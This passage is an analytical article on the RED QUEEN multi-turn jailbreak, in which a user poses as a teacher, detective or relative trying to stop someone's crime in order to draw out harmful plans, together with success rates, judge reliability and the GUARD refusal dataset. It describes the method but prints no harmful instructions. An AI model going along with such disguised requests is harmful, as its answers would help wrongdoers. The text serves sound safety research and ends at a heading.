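# RED QUEEN: a multi-turn jailbreak that hides harmful intent, and the dataset built to stop it

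## What is RED QUEEN, and how does it hide harmful intent?

RED QUEEN is a research project on jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a chat model to give help that its safety training should make it refuse. Its RED QUEEN ATTACK is a jailbreak in which the user, usually over several messages, poses as someone trying to stop another person's wrongdoing. Its RED QUEEN GUARD is a set of about 11,200 training examples meant to make models resist that attack. In *Red Queen*, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) tried the attack on four families of language models and reported that every model was vulnerable. The six researchers came from the University of Southern California and Hippocratic AI, a company that builds language models for healthcare.

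### Safety training and jailbreaks

A language model learns from a vast body of text, some of which contains dangerous knowledge. Developers therefore add safety training, showing the model examples of good and bad responses or rewarding the responses that people prefer, until it tends to decline requests for harmful help. The dangerous knowledge mostly remains in the model, but safety training changes which requests bring it out.

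Developers also pay testers to attack their models, use the results in further training, and put filters around the finished product. *SoK*, a review of multi-turn jailbreaks by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), describes all these defenses and judges them still imperfect against an attacker who adapts.

Most early jailbreaks fit into a single turn, meaning one user message. People wrote them by hand, and researchers later automated the search for wording that would get past a model's training. Because the whole attack is in one message, a filter can check all of it by reading that message.

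A multi-turn attack spreads the evidence of harmful intent across several messages, with the model replying in between, so each message may look harmless by itself. Li and colleagues stress that earlier turns change how the model interprets later ones. A request that would look suspicious as the first message can seem like a natural next step in a conversation about something respectable. A filter has to check the whole conversation, because it will miss this if it checks only the latest message.

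Concealment here means presenting a harmful request so that its purpose appears benign. It is separate from using several turns, since a user can hide a bad purpose in one message or ask bluntly for something harmful five times in a row. The RED QUEEN ATTACK always uses concealment but does not always use several turns, as the make-up of its dataset shows.

### Publication and name

The study first appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 26 September 2024, and the researchers revised it on 7 June 2025. It came out that July under a new title, *Red Queen: Exposing Latent Multi-Turn Risks in Large Language Models*, in the Findings of ACL 2025, a volume of papers from the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna.

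The published abstract adds two things to the first one: a link to research on theory of mind (the ability to infer what another agent believes or intends) and a comparison with earlier jailbreaks. The two versions also differ on some points of fact, so it matters which one a reader uses.

The name probably comes from *Resident Evil*, the video game and film series in which the Red Queen is an artificial intelligence that controls an underground laboratory. The first version of the paper opens with an epigraph about her. Readers may instead associate the name with Lewis Carroll or with the "Red Queen" hypothesis about evolutionary arms races.

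### The same action, asked about in two ways

The researchers began with a small test on GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. They asked it about each of 100 harmful actions in two ways. GPT-4o refused every time they asked how to do the action, but it gave a definition for 96% of the actions when they asked what the action was.

The second figure, 96%, is not a failure rate. Dictionaries and newspapers also explain what crimes are, and a model that refused to do so would be of little use to students, journalists and worried parents. The test shows that GPT-4o was responding to the form of the question rather than avoiding the topic. Asking "how to" do something suggests that the user intends to act, so an attacker needs a way to ask for practical detail without revealing that intention. The test covers only one model and does not show that such a way exists, but it explains why the researchers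 looked for one.

### Stated and hidden intent

To describe the opening more exactly, the study divides a request into four parts:

- **S**, the scenario: the circumstances in which the user asks
- **T**, the task: what the user asks for
- **I**, the intent: the purpose that the listener infers
- **R**, the response

The study's harmless example is a tourist asking for directions. S is that the speaker is a visitor who does not know the area, and T is the request for directions. The tourist needn't add "because I want to go there", since any listener can infer that from S and T. The inferred I then shapes R: a helpful listener gives a route that a stranger can follow and leaves out the history of the street. In most ordinary conversation, people leave their purposes unsaid and rely on others to infer them, and a model that could not do so would be a poor assistant.

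Now suppose that the purpose, I, is harmful. If the user states it, safety training has something to react to. But the user can instead describe a scenario that comes with a respectable purpose of its own. This stated intent fits S and T, while the real intent appears nowhere in the conversation. A model that checks the stated intent therefore finds nothing wrong and performs T.

In the RED QUEEN ATTACK, the user pretends to have discovered that someone else is planning to do harm and asks for help preventing it, but the help requested would be just as useful to the wrongdoer.

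This kind of lie is hard for a safety system to handle because the story is sometimes true. Teachers do worry about what a pupil is planning, and relatives do find alarming things. An honest user and a dishonest one could type exactly the same words, and the model then could not tell them apart from the text alone. It can still assess R. Instructions are equally useful to anyone who gets them, so a model could consider what its answer would make possible in the wrong hands without deciding whether the user is sincere. A model that applied this rule too broadly would over-refuse, turning away legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones. The formal account does not settle whether a weak theory of mind is really what lets the attack through.

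### How the researchers built the dataset

The attack dataset combines a list of harmful actions with a set of scenarios. Each scenario is a conversation template that gives the user a role and a protective reason for asking, and leaves a blank for the harmful action.

The actions come from BeaverTails, an existing safety dataset that sorts harmful material into 14 categories, including terrorism and organised crime, financial crime, privacy violation, animal abuse, self-harm and hate speech. The researchers took 100 actions from each category, for a total of 1,400. To reduce near-duplicates, they used clustering to group similar texts and sampled across the groups. Each action is a short phrase, with an average length of about four to seven tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), depending on the category.

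The list ranges from grave crimes to petty misconduct and some legal behaviour that mainly puts the person doing it at risk. Some categories also fit the templates poorly. The pretend scenario needs a person who is planning an action, but the researchers noted that entries under hate speech and controversial topics are often about saying something, which makes the story less believable.

Combining 1,400 actions with 40 scenarios gives the study's total of 56,000 items. The scenarios appear to be ten roles, each in four lengths (one, three, four and five turns). In five of the roles, the user claims to be a teacher, police officer, detective, lawyer or priest. The other five are defined by the user's relationship to the supposed wrongdoer, who may be a friend, a neighbour, a son, another relative or just "someone".

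If that is right, a good part of the "multi-turn" dataset is not multi-turn at all. Both abstracts speak of 56,000 multi-turn items, but the paper's own appendix points the other way:

- It gives message lengths for all ten roles at three, four and five turns. That accounts for 30 scenarios and leaves ten over.
- Its combined average for "multi-turn" scenarios covers only those three lengths. The user's messages in the teacher scenario average 39.0, 29.0 and 24.8 tokens at the three lengths. The mean is 30.9, which is exactly the combined figure in the appendix.
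- The success rates for GPT-4o, which the appendix breaks down by role, all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 5,600. That is 1,400 actions times four lengths. With three lengths the total would be 4,200, and some of the printed percentages would be impossible.

The fourth length is almost certainly the single-turn version, which the researchers use elsewhere in the paper to measure the effect of concealment alone. That would mean 14,000 items, a quarter of the dataset, consist of one message, and the other 42,000 are multi-turn. The experiments need the single-turn version for comparison, but any average over the whole dataset mixes the two kinds of attack.

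The dataset's headline size also needs care because items within a template differ only in the short phrase that names the action. The dataset therefore tests many harms but uses only ten roles, all built on the same protective idea. A percentage calculated over 56,000 items is precise to a fraction of a point for these templates, but it is much less useful for predicting how a model would respond to a new role, or to the same role worded differently. It would help to know how the templates were written, but the two versions of the paper differ on how much of the scenarios was written by people.

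### Who writes the model's replies?

The templates supply both the user's messages and the assistant's replies between them. The replies make up most of the text. In the five-turn scenarios based on occupations, they average 122 tokens, while the user's messages average 28. The model under test thus appears to receive a prewritten conversation and add only the final reply, which a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) then labels harmful or harmless.

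A live conversation works differently. Li and colleagues describe it as a loop. At turn *t* the attacker sends a query *q*<sub>*t*</sub>, the model answers with *r*<sub>*t*</sub>, and the pair joins the history:

*H*<sub>*t*</sub> = *H*<sub>*t*−1</sub> ∪ {(*q*<sub>*t*</sub>, *r*<sub>*t*</sub>)}

Every later reply depends on the conversation history, so a refusal or a cautious answer at the second turn changes everything after it. When the replies come from a template, the model can't give such an answer at that turn, because the history already contains cooperative replies attributed to it.

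For this reason, the label "multi-turn" is open to dispute even for the 42,000 longer items. Li and colleagues count an attack within a single conversation as multi-turn only if it includes at least two queries, each answered by the target model, and they exclude single prompts that contain invented dialogue. RED QUEEN is not among the 45 methods they review. They give no reason, and their search may simply have missed it.

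Fixed replies help the experiment because every model faces exactly the same conversation, so a difference in the final response comes from the model and not from how the chat went. The drawback is that the results describe only how models continue a prepared transcript. An attacker who typed the same messages into an ordinary chat window would get the model's own replies, and might do better or worse. The paper includes one successful attack on ChatGPT's public website, where users normally cannot write the model's side of the conversation, but one example doesn't show how often the attack works there.

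## How often did the attack succeed?

In 2024 the RED QUEEN ATTACK got a harmful answer from GPT-4o in up to 87.6% of attempts. The multi-turn versions succeeded about 45% of the time on average across the ten models in the study. Both figures depend on what the researchers counted as a harmful answer.

### What counted as success

The attack success rate is the percentage of attempts whose final response a judge labels harmful. Jiang and colleagues used a fairly low threshold for harm, counting both detailed plans for the harmful action and hints that might help someone form a plan, such as suggestions about tools or timing.

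An attack counted as a success only if the response was about the harmful action. When an attack failed, the model often wrote a harmless plan for something related instead of refusing. In one failed attempt under the teacher role, it wrote a plan for preparing a literature presentation. Counting every plan as a success would have inflated the results.

Nobody tested whether the plans would work, and a response could count as a success even if every practical detail was wrong. The success rate therefore shows how often safety training failed to stop the model, but it is a poor measure of how much a criminal would gain. Each response was also labelled only yes or no, so a vague hint about a petty offence counts as much as full instructions for a serious crime.

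### How reliable was the judge?

The study produced far too many responses for people to read, so the researchers needed an automatic judge. They drew 100 attack responses at random and had three people label each one. The three agreed every time. The researchers then checked four existing judges against those labels:

- A keyword search, which counts any response without a typical refusal word as a success, agreed with the human labels on 71% of the responses.
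- GPT-4o, scoring harmfulness up to 10 with only a 10 counting as success, agreed on 53%.
- Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, agreed on 49%.
- A classifier built on BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, agreed on 33%.

Long responses led these judges to make errors, and so did the warnings that models attach to harmful content. GPT-4o gave one response a score of 1, then a 10 after the researchers deleted its cautionary sentences. The keyword search counted the word "illegal" in a warning as a refusal.

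The researchers therefore wrote a new prompt for judging whether a response contains a detailed plan or hints towards one. With this prompt, Llama3-70B matched the human labels on 96% of the sample and GPT-4o on 94%. The researchers chose Llama3-70B, partly because it cost less.

The 96% figure probably overstates the new judge's accuracy, because the researchers wrote its prompt after studying how the other judges had gone wrong on the same 100 responses. They also tested it on 300 labelled examples from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, where it agreed with the labels 87% of the time. GPT-4o with the older scoring prompt reached 85.7% and Llama Guard 85%, so the new judge's large lead on RED QUEEN responses nearly disappeared. The new judge is still a reasonable choice for this study, which needed to score long plans with disclaimers attached, but the 96% applies only to that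 kind of response.

On the outside examples, the new judge wrongly labelled 18% of harmless responses harmful and missed 4% of the harmful ones. The error rates printed for the four older judges are inconsistent with these. They match those judges' agreement figures only if about 190 of the 300 responses were harmful, while the new judge's match only if about 110 were. The false positive and false negative columns are most likely swapped for the older judges. If so, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless responses and the older GPT-4o judge 10%, both lower than the new judge's rate.

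### Results for the ten models

Each model ran with a one-line system prompt telling it to be a helpful assistant and no extra safety instructions. As a baseline, the researchers asked directly how to carry out each of the 1,400 actions. They also tried a single-turn version of the attack, which puts all the user's messages into one. The last column below is the mean of the success rates at three, four and five turns.

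| Model | Direct request (%) | Single-turn attack (%) | Multi-turn mean (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-7B | 10.93 | 21.28 | 26.38 |
| Qwen2-72B | 1.25 | 29.64 | 49.20 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 0.57 | 10.51 | 31.14 |
| Mixtral-8×22B | 22.95 | 36.63 | 39.91 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.79 | 36.84 | 19.79 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.93 | 20.36 | 68.31 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 2.29 | 26.71 | 37.87 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 2.36 | 23.77 | 50.21 |
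| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 49.09 | 44.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 64.73 | 82.08 |

The attack succeeded more often than the direct request on every model, usually by a wide margin. GPT-4o was an outlier, with a mean success rate almost twice that of a typical model in the table. Only two other models, Llama3-70B and Llama3.1-405B, gave harmful answers more than half the time. Mixtral-8×22B and Qwen2-7B often answered the direct request too, so a good part of the attack's success on them may have nothing to do with the disguise.

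The judge's errors matter much more for the low figures than for the high ones. Suppose that the error rates from JailbreakBench applied here as well. The observed rate would then relate to the true one like this:

observed = 0.96 × true + 0.18 × (1 − true)

GPT-4o's 82.08% would correspond to a true rate of 82.2%, and Llama3-8B's 19.79% to 2.3%. These adjusted rates are illustrations rather than corrections, because the judge made fewer mistakes on the sample of RED QUEEN responses. The judge also rarely mistakes a plain refusal for harmful help. On direct requests, it labelled fewer than 3% of responses harmful for eight of the ten models. Harmless plans that models write instead of refusing are harder to judge. Still, the claim that GPT-4o was highly vulnerable is much more reliable than any exact figure for Llama3-8B.

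The published headline rates are higher than the means in the table because each comes from a single conversation length. GPT-4o's 87.6% is for the three-turn version, which succeeded most often against this model. The rate was 73.4% at four turns, and the mean over all three lengths was 82.08%.

The paper's abstract has reported two different attack success rates for Llama3-70B. The 2024 version gave 75.4%, the rate at four turns, and the revised version gives 77.1%, the rate at five turns. The results table is the same in both versions, so the increase comes from choosing a different figure, not from a new experiment. The model's mean rate is 68.31%, well below both.

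These results all come from 2024 models, which newer models have since replaced, so they don't show how a current model would respond. Multi-turn attacks in general still work on newer systems. In 2026 Cisco, the networking company, tested closed models with other multi-turn attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2.19% of the time against single-turn attacks and 11.16% against multi-turn ones. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%.

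### Prewritten replies

Each of the ten models added only the last reply to a prewritten conversation, so it matters who wrote the earlier ones.

According to the first version of the paper, Llama3-70B drafted those earlier replies and people then polished them. It was also one of the ten targets, and it judged the results. A transcript close to its own style might have been easier for Llama3-70B to continue, which would raise the attack's success rate against it. The study did not test for this. This effect can't be the main explanation for the attack's success, since the attack succeeded more often against GPT-4o, which had no part in writing the replies.

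A larger concern is that the script may not work when the target writes every reply itself, because the attacker's next prepared message may make little sense after an unexpected answer.

### Testing the attack in live conversations

In a study from the University of Oulu in Finland, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) tested the script in live conversations. *AVISE* presents a software framework for testing the security of AI systems and demonstrates it with RED QUEEN. They picked 25 cases from the original study, covering five roles and a handful of serious crimes, and sent the messages one at a time to nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Most of the nine are newer than those in the original study.

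The researchers tested every model in two ways. In the fixed-script runs, the attacker's messages stayed the same whatever the model replied. In the adapted runs, another language model could change the later messages to suit the conversation. People then read each final response and counted the attack as successful if it contained instructions or details that could realistically help someone commit the crime.

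By these human labels, 19 of the 225 fixed-script attempts (8.4%) and 108 of the 225 adapted attempts (48%) succeeded. The paper's text gives 7% and 47%, slightly lower than the rates calculated from its own counts. The table shows each model's successes out of 25, along with the verdicts of the study's automatic judge on the fixed-script runs.

| Model | Fixed script, human labels | Fixed script, automatic judge | Adapted messages, human labels |
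|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 2 | 13 | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **19** | **60** | **108** |

Lempinen and colleagues attribute most of the low counts in the first column to conversations drifting away from the script, rather than to safety training. Each target wrote its own replies, so the final answers were often beside the point. The three Llama models gave no harmful answers to the fixed script, but each gave at least 16 when the messages were adapted to the conversation. Only Qwen 3.5 35B and Nemotron 3 Super 120B resisted the attack in both kinds of run.

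A human attacker would probably fall between the two conditions, because few people would keep pasting prepared messages into a chat that had moved on to something else, but not everyone would adjust them skilfully. So neither 8.4% nor 48% should be read as RED QUEEN's success rate in live use.

The figures for single models are also rough, because each is based on only 25 cases. The 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the observed count) runs from 17% to 51% for 8 successes and from 65% to 94% for 21. Even a model with no successes could have a true rate of up to 13%. These ranges treat the cases as a random sample, but the researchers chose them by hand and reused the same few crimes across roles. The difference between 2 and 21 successes in the adapted runs is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 16 and 17 could easily be.

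The automatic judge did badly on the fixed script. Of the 60 responses it labelled harmful, people judged 44 to be harmless. (The count of 60 comes from the paper's case-by-case results; its summary table gives 59.) The judge's labels alone would make Nemotron 3 Nano look like the most vulnerable model, with 13 failures, but people found only two. In the adapted runs, the same judge was right 92% of the time.

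The researchers wrote the judge's instructions with the adapted conversations in mind, and drifting conversations produced a kind of answer that the judge handled poorly. True successes were also rarer in the fixed-script runs, so false alarms made up a larger share of the successes it counted. A judge's accuracy on one kind of conversation is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another, and anyone who reuses the RED QUEEN judge on new models would need to check it again.

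Some responses are hard for people to classify too. A model may explain how to recognise that someone is preparing a crime, and the explanation may include details that would help the person preparing it. Such answers are bound to be common because RED QUEEN's cover story is about prevention.

### Why the rates differ so much

Live conversation may remove most of the attack's power, but comparing the Oulu study's 8.4% success rate with the original average of about 45% doesn't establish this. The studies used different models and judges, and the original list of 1,400 actions included petty and even legal behaviour, while the Oulu cases were all serious. Lempinen and colleagues also capped the length of most models' answers, which could have cut off some harmful material. Isolating the effect of live conversation would require testing the same model on the same cases with both prewritten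 and live replies, which neither study did.

The comparison between fixed and adapted messages is sounder because both used the same models and cases. It shows that RED QUEEN's basic disguise could still work on several newer models when the exact script did not.

Other researchers have used RED QUEEN as a baseline for their own attacks, and their results add to the variation in reported success rates. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more varied set of multi-turn jailbreaks and compared it with earlier ones. Its figures imply a success rate of about 7% for RED QUEEN on Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama Guard as the judge. That rate may be unreliable, because Llama Guard matched human judgments on only 49% of RED QUEEN responses in the original study, though *MultiBreak* used a later version of it.

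An adapted version of RED QUEEN did much better in *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026), succeeding 28% to 70% of the time on eight open-weight models with a protective safety prompt. However, these tests used a different judge, more turns and repeated tries.

All three of these later studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. The attack succeeded against it 0% of the time with the Oulu group's fixed script, about 7% in Song and colleagues' test, 28% in Rahman and colleagues' test, and 64% with the Oulu group's adapted messages.

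## What made the attack succeed?

Concealing the harmful intent contributed most to the attack's success. Jiang and colleagues tested concealment and the use of several turns separately and then together. Against GPT-4o, a direct request succeeded 0.6% of the time, and using several turns without concealment succeeded 0.9% of the time. Concealment in a single message raised the success rate to 64.7%, and concealment over three turns raised it to 87.6%.

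The table gives the same comparison for all ten models, as percentage-point changes in the success rate. The first two columns of figures show the change from a direct request. The last shows the change when the researchers spread the concealed request over three turns instead of one.

| Model | Turns alone | Concealment alone | Three turns added to concealment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-7B | −9.8 | +10.4 | +5.9 |
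| Qwen2-72B | −0.3 | +28.4 | +8.6 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | +0.7 | +9.9 | +19.1 |
| Mixtral-8×22B | +2.2 | +13.7 | −8.6 |
| Llama3-8B | +0.4 | +36.1 | −23.5 |
| Llama3-70B | +0.2 | +19.4 | +32.1 |
| Llama3.1-70B | +3.4 | +24.4 | +10.9 |
| Llama3.1-405B | +5.8 | +21.4 | +29.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.9 | +48.5 | −18.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +64.1 | +22.9 |
| **Mean** | **+0.4** | **+27.6** | **+7.8** |

Concealing the harmful intent raised the success rate on every model, but the effect of adding turns varied much more. On Mixtral-8×7B, Llama3-70B and Llama3.1-405B, the extra turns raised the rate more than concealment had. On Mixtral-8×22B, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, three turns succeeded less often than a single message. Five turns succeeded more often than a single message on Mixtral-8×22B and GPT-4o-mini, but Llama3-8B was most vulnerable to the single message.

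### Two problems with the comparison

The test of turns alone is weak because the user just repeats a vague request for a plan, and the assistant gives the same stock offer of help each time. It therefore measures the effect of repetition rather than of a developing conversation. The repetition may have made the request harder to answer, since Qwen2-7B gave harmful answers to 10.9% of direct requests but only 1.1% of the repeated ones.

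The other problem is that, besides extra turns, the three-turn attack adds two prewritten replies in which the assistant is already cooperating with the user. The single message has no such replies, and the researchers reworded the user's text when they merged it. The last column of the table therefore combines the effects of extra turns, cooperative replies, longer text and different wording. To separate these effects, the researchers could have put the whole transcript into one message, or kept the turns and made the assistant's replies neutral.

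### Extra turns or extra attempts?

Later experiments confirm that repetition achieves little. Li and colleagues tested three approaches on four models: a blunt request, the same request repeated with small changes after each refusal, and a conversation that moved gradually towards the request. Compared with the blunt request, repetition raised the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points, while the gradual conversation raised it by 39 to 62. On GPT-4o, the blunt request succeeded 12% of the time, repetition 18% and the gradual conversation 71%. The content of the earlier turns clearly matters, but a gradual conversation also makes the final request look more innocent, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of multiple turns from that of concealment either.

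Song and colleagues found that the advantage of their multi-turn jailbreaks over single-turn ones grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single-turn prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points. Some of the gap may come from better writing in the multi-turn conversations, since a different model wrote the single-turn prompts, and from selection, since the researchers had kept multi-turn conversations that worked well against a set of test models.

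Repeating the attack also made it more likely to succeed at least once. Song and colleagues tried each RED QUEEN prompt ten times instead of once against GPT-4.1-mini, without changing the prompts or the number of turns. The share of prompts that succeeded at least once rose from 58% to 93% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and from 6% to 22% with Llama Guard as the judge.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested how much other multi-turn attacks depend on this sort of persistence. They ran five attacks, first with up to 50 exchanges with the target, then with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Three of the five succeeded much less often under the tighter limits, with one falling from 64.8% to 30.8% on GPT-4o. The other two lost at most 7.5 percentage points on any of the four targets. The limits cut retries, restarts and total exchanges together,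 so the results don't isolate the effect of the number of turns.

RED QUEEN was not among the five attacks. Its original success rates appear to be based on one response per prompt, so retries can't have inflated them. A persistent attacker may succeed more often than those rates indicate.

### Do longer conversations work better?

The attack's mean success rate over the ten models rose with the number of turns, from 32.0% with one to 39.8% with three, 45.7% with four and 49.4% with five. Jiang and colleagues suggest, without testing either explanation, that more interaction makes the attacker's story more believable and that models handle long conversations less well.

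Results for individual models were less regular. The attack's success rate on Qwen2-7B fell from 27.2% at three turns to 17.4% at four, then rose to 34.5% at five. The rate for GPT-4o also dipped at four. Some of these swings may have little to do with the number of turns, because the wording also changes with the length and each length has only ten templates.

The upward pattern did not hold for some of the largest models, such as Llama3.1-405B and Qwen2-72B. The researchers speculated that advanced attention mechanisms help these models focus on the end of the conversation. Attention is how a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. They pointed to Llama3's rotary position embedding, a way of representing the order of tokens, and Qwen2's grouped-query attention, which saves memory by letting parts of the attention mechanism share data.

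These features cannot explain a difference between large and small models, because the small ones have them too. Llama3-8B uses rotary position embedding, and Qwen2-7B uses grouped-query attention. Llama3-70B is also in one of the credited families, yet the attack's success rate against it rose from 52.4% at three turns to 77.1% at five. Qwen2-72B is a doubtful exception, since the rate against it rose from 38.3% to 55.2% at four turns and then barely changed.

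### Are larger models more vulnerable?

The study includes five pairs of models, each a smaller and a larger model from the same family. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often against the larger model in 14 of the 15 comparisons (five pairs at three lengths). The exception was Mixtral at three turns, where the two models were less than two points apart.

In the single-turn version, however, the larger Llama models gave harmful answers less often. The rate was 36.8% for Llama3-8B and 20.4% for Llama3-70B, and it was 26.7% for Llama3.1-70B and 23.8% for Llama3.1-405B. Greater size therefore did not make the Llama models more susceptible to the disguise itself. The larger models were more vulnerable only when the disguise came with a longer conversation and prewritten replies.

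Size also doesn't explain the difference between two equally large models. The multi-turn attacks succeeded 68.31% of the time on Llama3-70B and 37.87% on Llama3.1-70B. This 30-point gap is wider than the gap between the small and large models in three of the five families.

One possible reason is that the newer model had better safety training. Another is that Llama3-70B helped draft the assistant's replies and may continue text in its own style more readily. Llama3-70B was the safer of the two in the single-turn version, which has no such replies. This fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it, because the attack's success rate on Llama3-8B, a closely related model, fell when the replies were included.

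Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with other attacks. Under their limits, and counting only responses that all three judges labelled harmful, Llama-3-70B was more vulnerable than Llama-3-8B to four of the five attacks. But more capable systems are not always more vulnerable. GPT-5 was less vulnerable than the older GPT-4o to all five attacks. The attack that worked best on GPT-4o succeeded 67.3% of the time on that model and 18.3% of the time on GPT-5. Some of that improvement may come from safeguards around GPT-5 rather than from the model.

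Some small models probably looked safer than they were, because the success rate counts a meaningless response as a failed attack, just like a refusal. In the responses the researchers read, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B sometimes misunderstood the scenario and wrote meaningless plans or random sentences. A model can therefore score well because it can't do the task, and that protection disappears as models improve.

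### Is weak theory of mind to blame?

The published version of the study says the attack exploits models' weak theory of mind. This is plausible, since a person who is good at judging other people's motives might wonder why someone who wants to prevent a crime needs a plan for committing it.

However, Jiang and colleagues never measured theory of mind in the ten models. They infer that it was weak from the attack's success, so they have no independent evidence for this explanation. A strong theory of mind also would not solve the whole problem, because an honest user could send the same messages.

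The explanation that models lack skill at understanding people is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' account of model size. They argue that larger models are more vulnerable because they understand language better and accept the fake scenario more easily. If understanding people were the missing skill, we would expect the models that follow the story best to be the hardest to fool.

Both claims could be true if following a story and questioning the storyteller are separate skills that develop at different speeds. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, found some support for this in a series of open-weight models, whose reading comprehension improved while their theory of mind did not keep pace. But Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, describes mixed results on whether models' behaviour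 shows a robust theory of mind at all.

There is also evidence that a model can stop refusing harmful requests without losing its theory of mind. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of three small models, including Llama-3-8B, on harmful and harmless requests. When they removed the pattern that best separated the two, the models stopped refusing harmful requests. The models' scores on three theory-of-mind tests changed by +2.4, −4.2 and +0.8 points, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

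So a model can comply with harmful requests without having a poor theory of mind. Kim and colleagues disabled refusal directly instead of deceiving the models, and we therefore can't tell from their experiment whether a better theory of mind would help a model see through a false story. The 4.2-point drop was also close to significant (p = 0.063), so a small effect is still possible.

A more direct test would be to ask each model, at the end of a RED QUEEN conversation, what the user might really want. If a model named the harmful possibility and still wrote the plan, its failure would be in not acting on that inference. It would also help to compare theory-of-mind scores with attack success among models of similar size.

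### Safety training that lags behind

Jiang and colleagues also offer a rival explanation from earlier work by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt. A model's general training gives it skills that apply in far more situations than its safety training covers. As models improve, they can follow longer stories and write better plans, but they may not have learned to refuse in those settings.

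This account fits more of the results. It explains why nearly all the models refused direct requests but often answered disguised ones, and why two models of the same size could differ, since their safety training may differ. It could also explain the reversal in the Llama pairs, because the larger models' safety training may have been good enough for single messages but not for longer conversations.

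The weakness of this explanation is that almost any successful jailbreak can be attributed to safety training that was too narrow, and the study did not examine what the models' safety training contained. The two explanations are also compatible, since models may be bad at inferring users' motives because safety training did not correct this.

### Roles and types of harm

The choice of role made a large difference. On GPT-4o, success ranged from 61% for the weakest role to 97% for the strongest, averaged over all four lengths. Roles connected with criminal investigation generally did best, perhaps because a request about a crime seems natural coming from them. In the researchers' own results for Llama3-8B, however, the priest role came first and the detective role came eighth out of ten, which contradicts their claim that the pattern held for every model.

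RED QUEEN suggests that the authority of a profession makes the attack more effective. On GPT-4o-mini, Llama3-8B and the two Llama3.1 models, the average success rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for the five occupations than for the five personal relationships. On GPT-4o, both groups averaged about 78%, and the teacher and lawyer roles succeeded less often than every relationship. Authority alone is therefore a poor explanation, and how well the role fits the request probably matters more.

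Success also varied with the type of harm. The attack did poorly in categories such as discrimination and sexually explicit material, where the original dataset is designed to elicit particular words or opinions. In these categories, a request for a plan often produced a neutral outline for researching the topic. Each role tended to be about equally effective across all categories.

Failed attacks often produced harmless plans, but this doesn't show that the model detected the danger. It may have accepted the story and misread which plan the user wanted, in which case a clearer request might have succeeded.

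### Comparison with earlier attacks

Jiang and colleagues compared RED QUEEN with five earlier jailbreaks on the same ten models. RED QUEEN succeeded 79% of the time on average. DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, came next at 48%. ArtPrompt, which hides words in pictures made of text characters, reached 28%, and the other three ranged from 6% to 12%. RED QUEEN came first on every model except Qwen2-7B, where ArtPrompt and DeepInception beat it.

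The comparison favours RED QUEEN in two ways. Only DeepInception and ArtPrompt used the same 50 harmful requests as RED QUEEN. For the other three attacks, the researchers drew 50 examples at random from each attack's own collection, so differences in the requests may explain part of the gap. They also ran RED QUEEN only in its five-turn version with the police role, which was one of its strongest.

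These choices had a large effect. Llama3.1-70B gave harmful answers 98% of the time in this comparison, but only 38% across all the five-turn scenarios in the main experiment. The role can't be the whole reason, because the police scenarios averaged 45% on this model over the four conversation lengths. The 50 requests probably fit the story better than the original 1,400 actions, some of which fit poorly. Across all ten models, the five-turn average in the main experiment was 49%, almost the same as DeepInception's 48% on a different set of requests.

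Song and colleagues' results also make the ranking look less secure. They compared RED QUEEN with CoSafe, one of the three attacks that had done badly in the original comparison, with an average of 10%. RED QUEEN did better on all five target models with Llama Guard as the judge, but CoSafe did better on four of the five with GPT-4o-mini.

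## Does RED QUEEN GUARD protect a model?

The RED QUEEN ATTACK almost never succeeds against models trained on RED QUEEN GUARD. These models are only partly protected against other multi-turn attacks, and an independent test found that the training also made a model refuse more harmless requests.

### How the researchers made the dataset

Jiang and colleagues took 20 attacks that had worked on Llama3.1-70B from each combination of the 40 scenarios and 14 categories of harm, which gives 40 × 14 × 20 = 11,200 conversations. If ten of the 40 scenarios are single messages, as the make-up of the attack dataset suggests, then 2,800 of these conversations are single messages.

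Each conversation comes with two possible final replies. The rejected reply is the harmful one Llama3.1-70B gave. The preferred reply, written by the larger Llama3.1-405B, is a refusal that explains why the action is illegal and considers the user's claimed role.

The attack succeeded against Llama3.1-405B about half the time, so to get these refusals from it, the researchers told it that the user seemed to have harmful intent and instructed it not to supply even a fictional plan. A model trained on the dataset gets no such warning and has to learn to give similar refusals from the conversation alone.

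Every conversation got the same warning, so the dataset contains no case in which the protective story is true and a helpful answer is right. Conversations about the legal behaviour on the list of actions also got the same warning, so some refusals may be wrong about the law.

### How the training works

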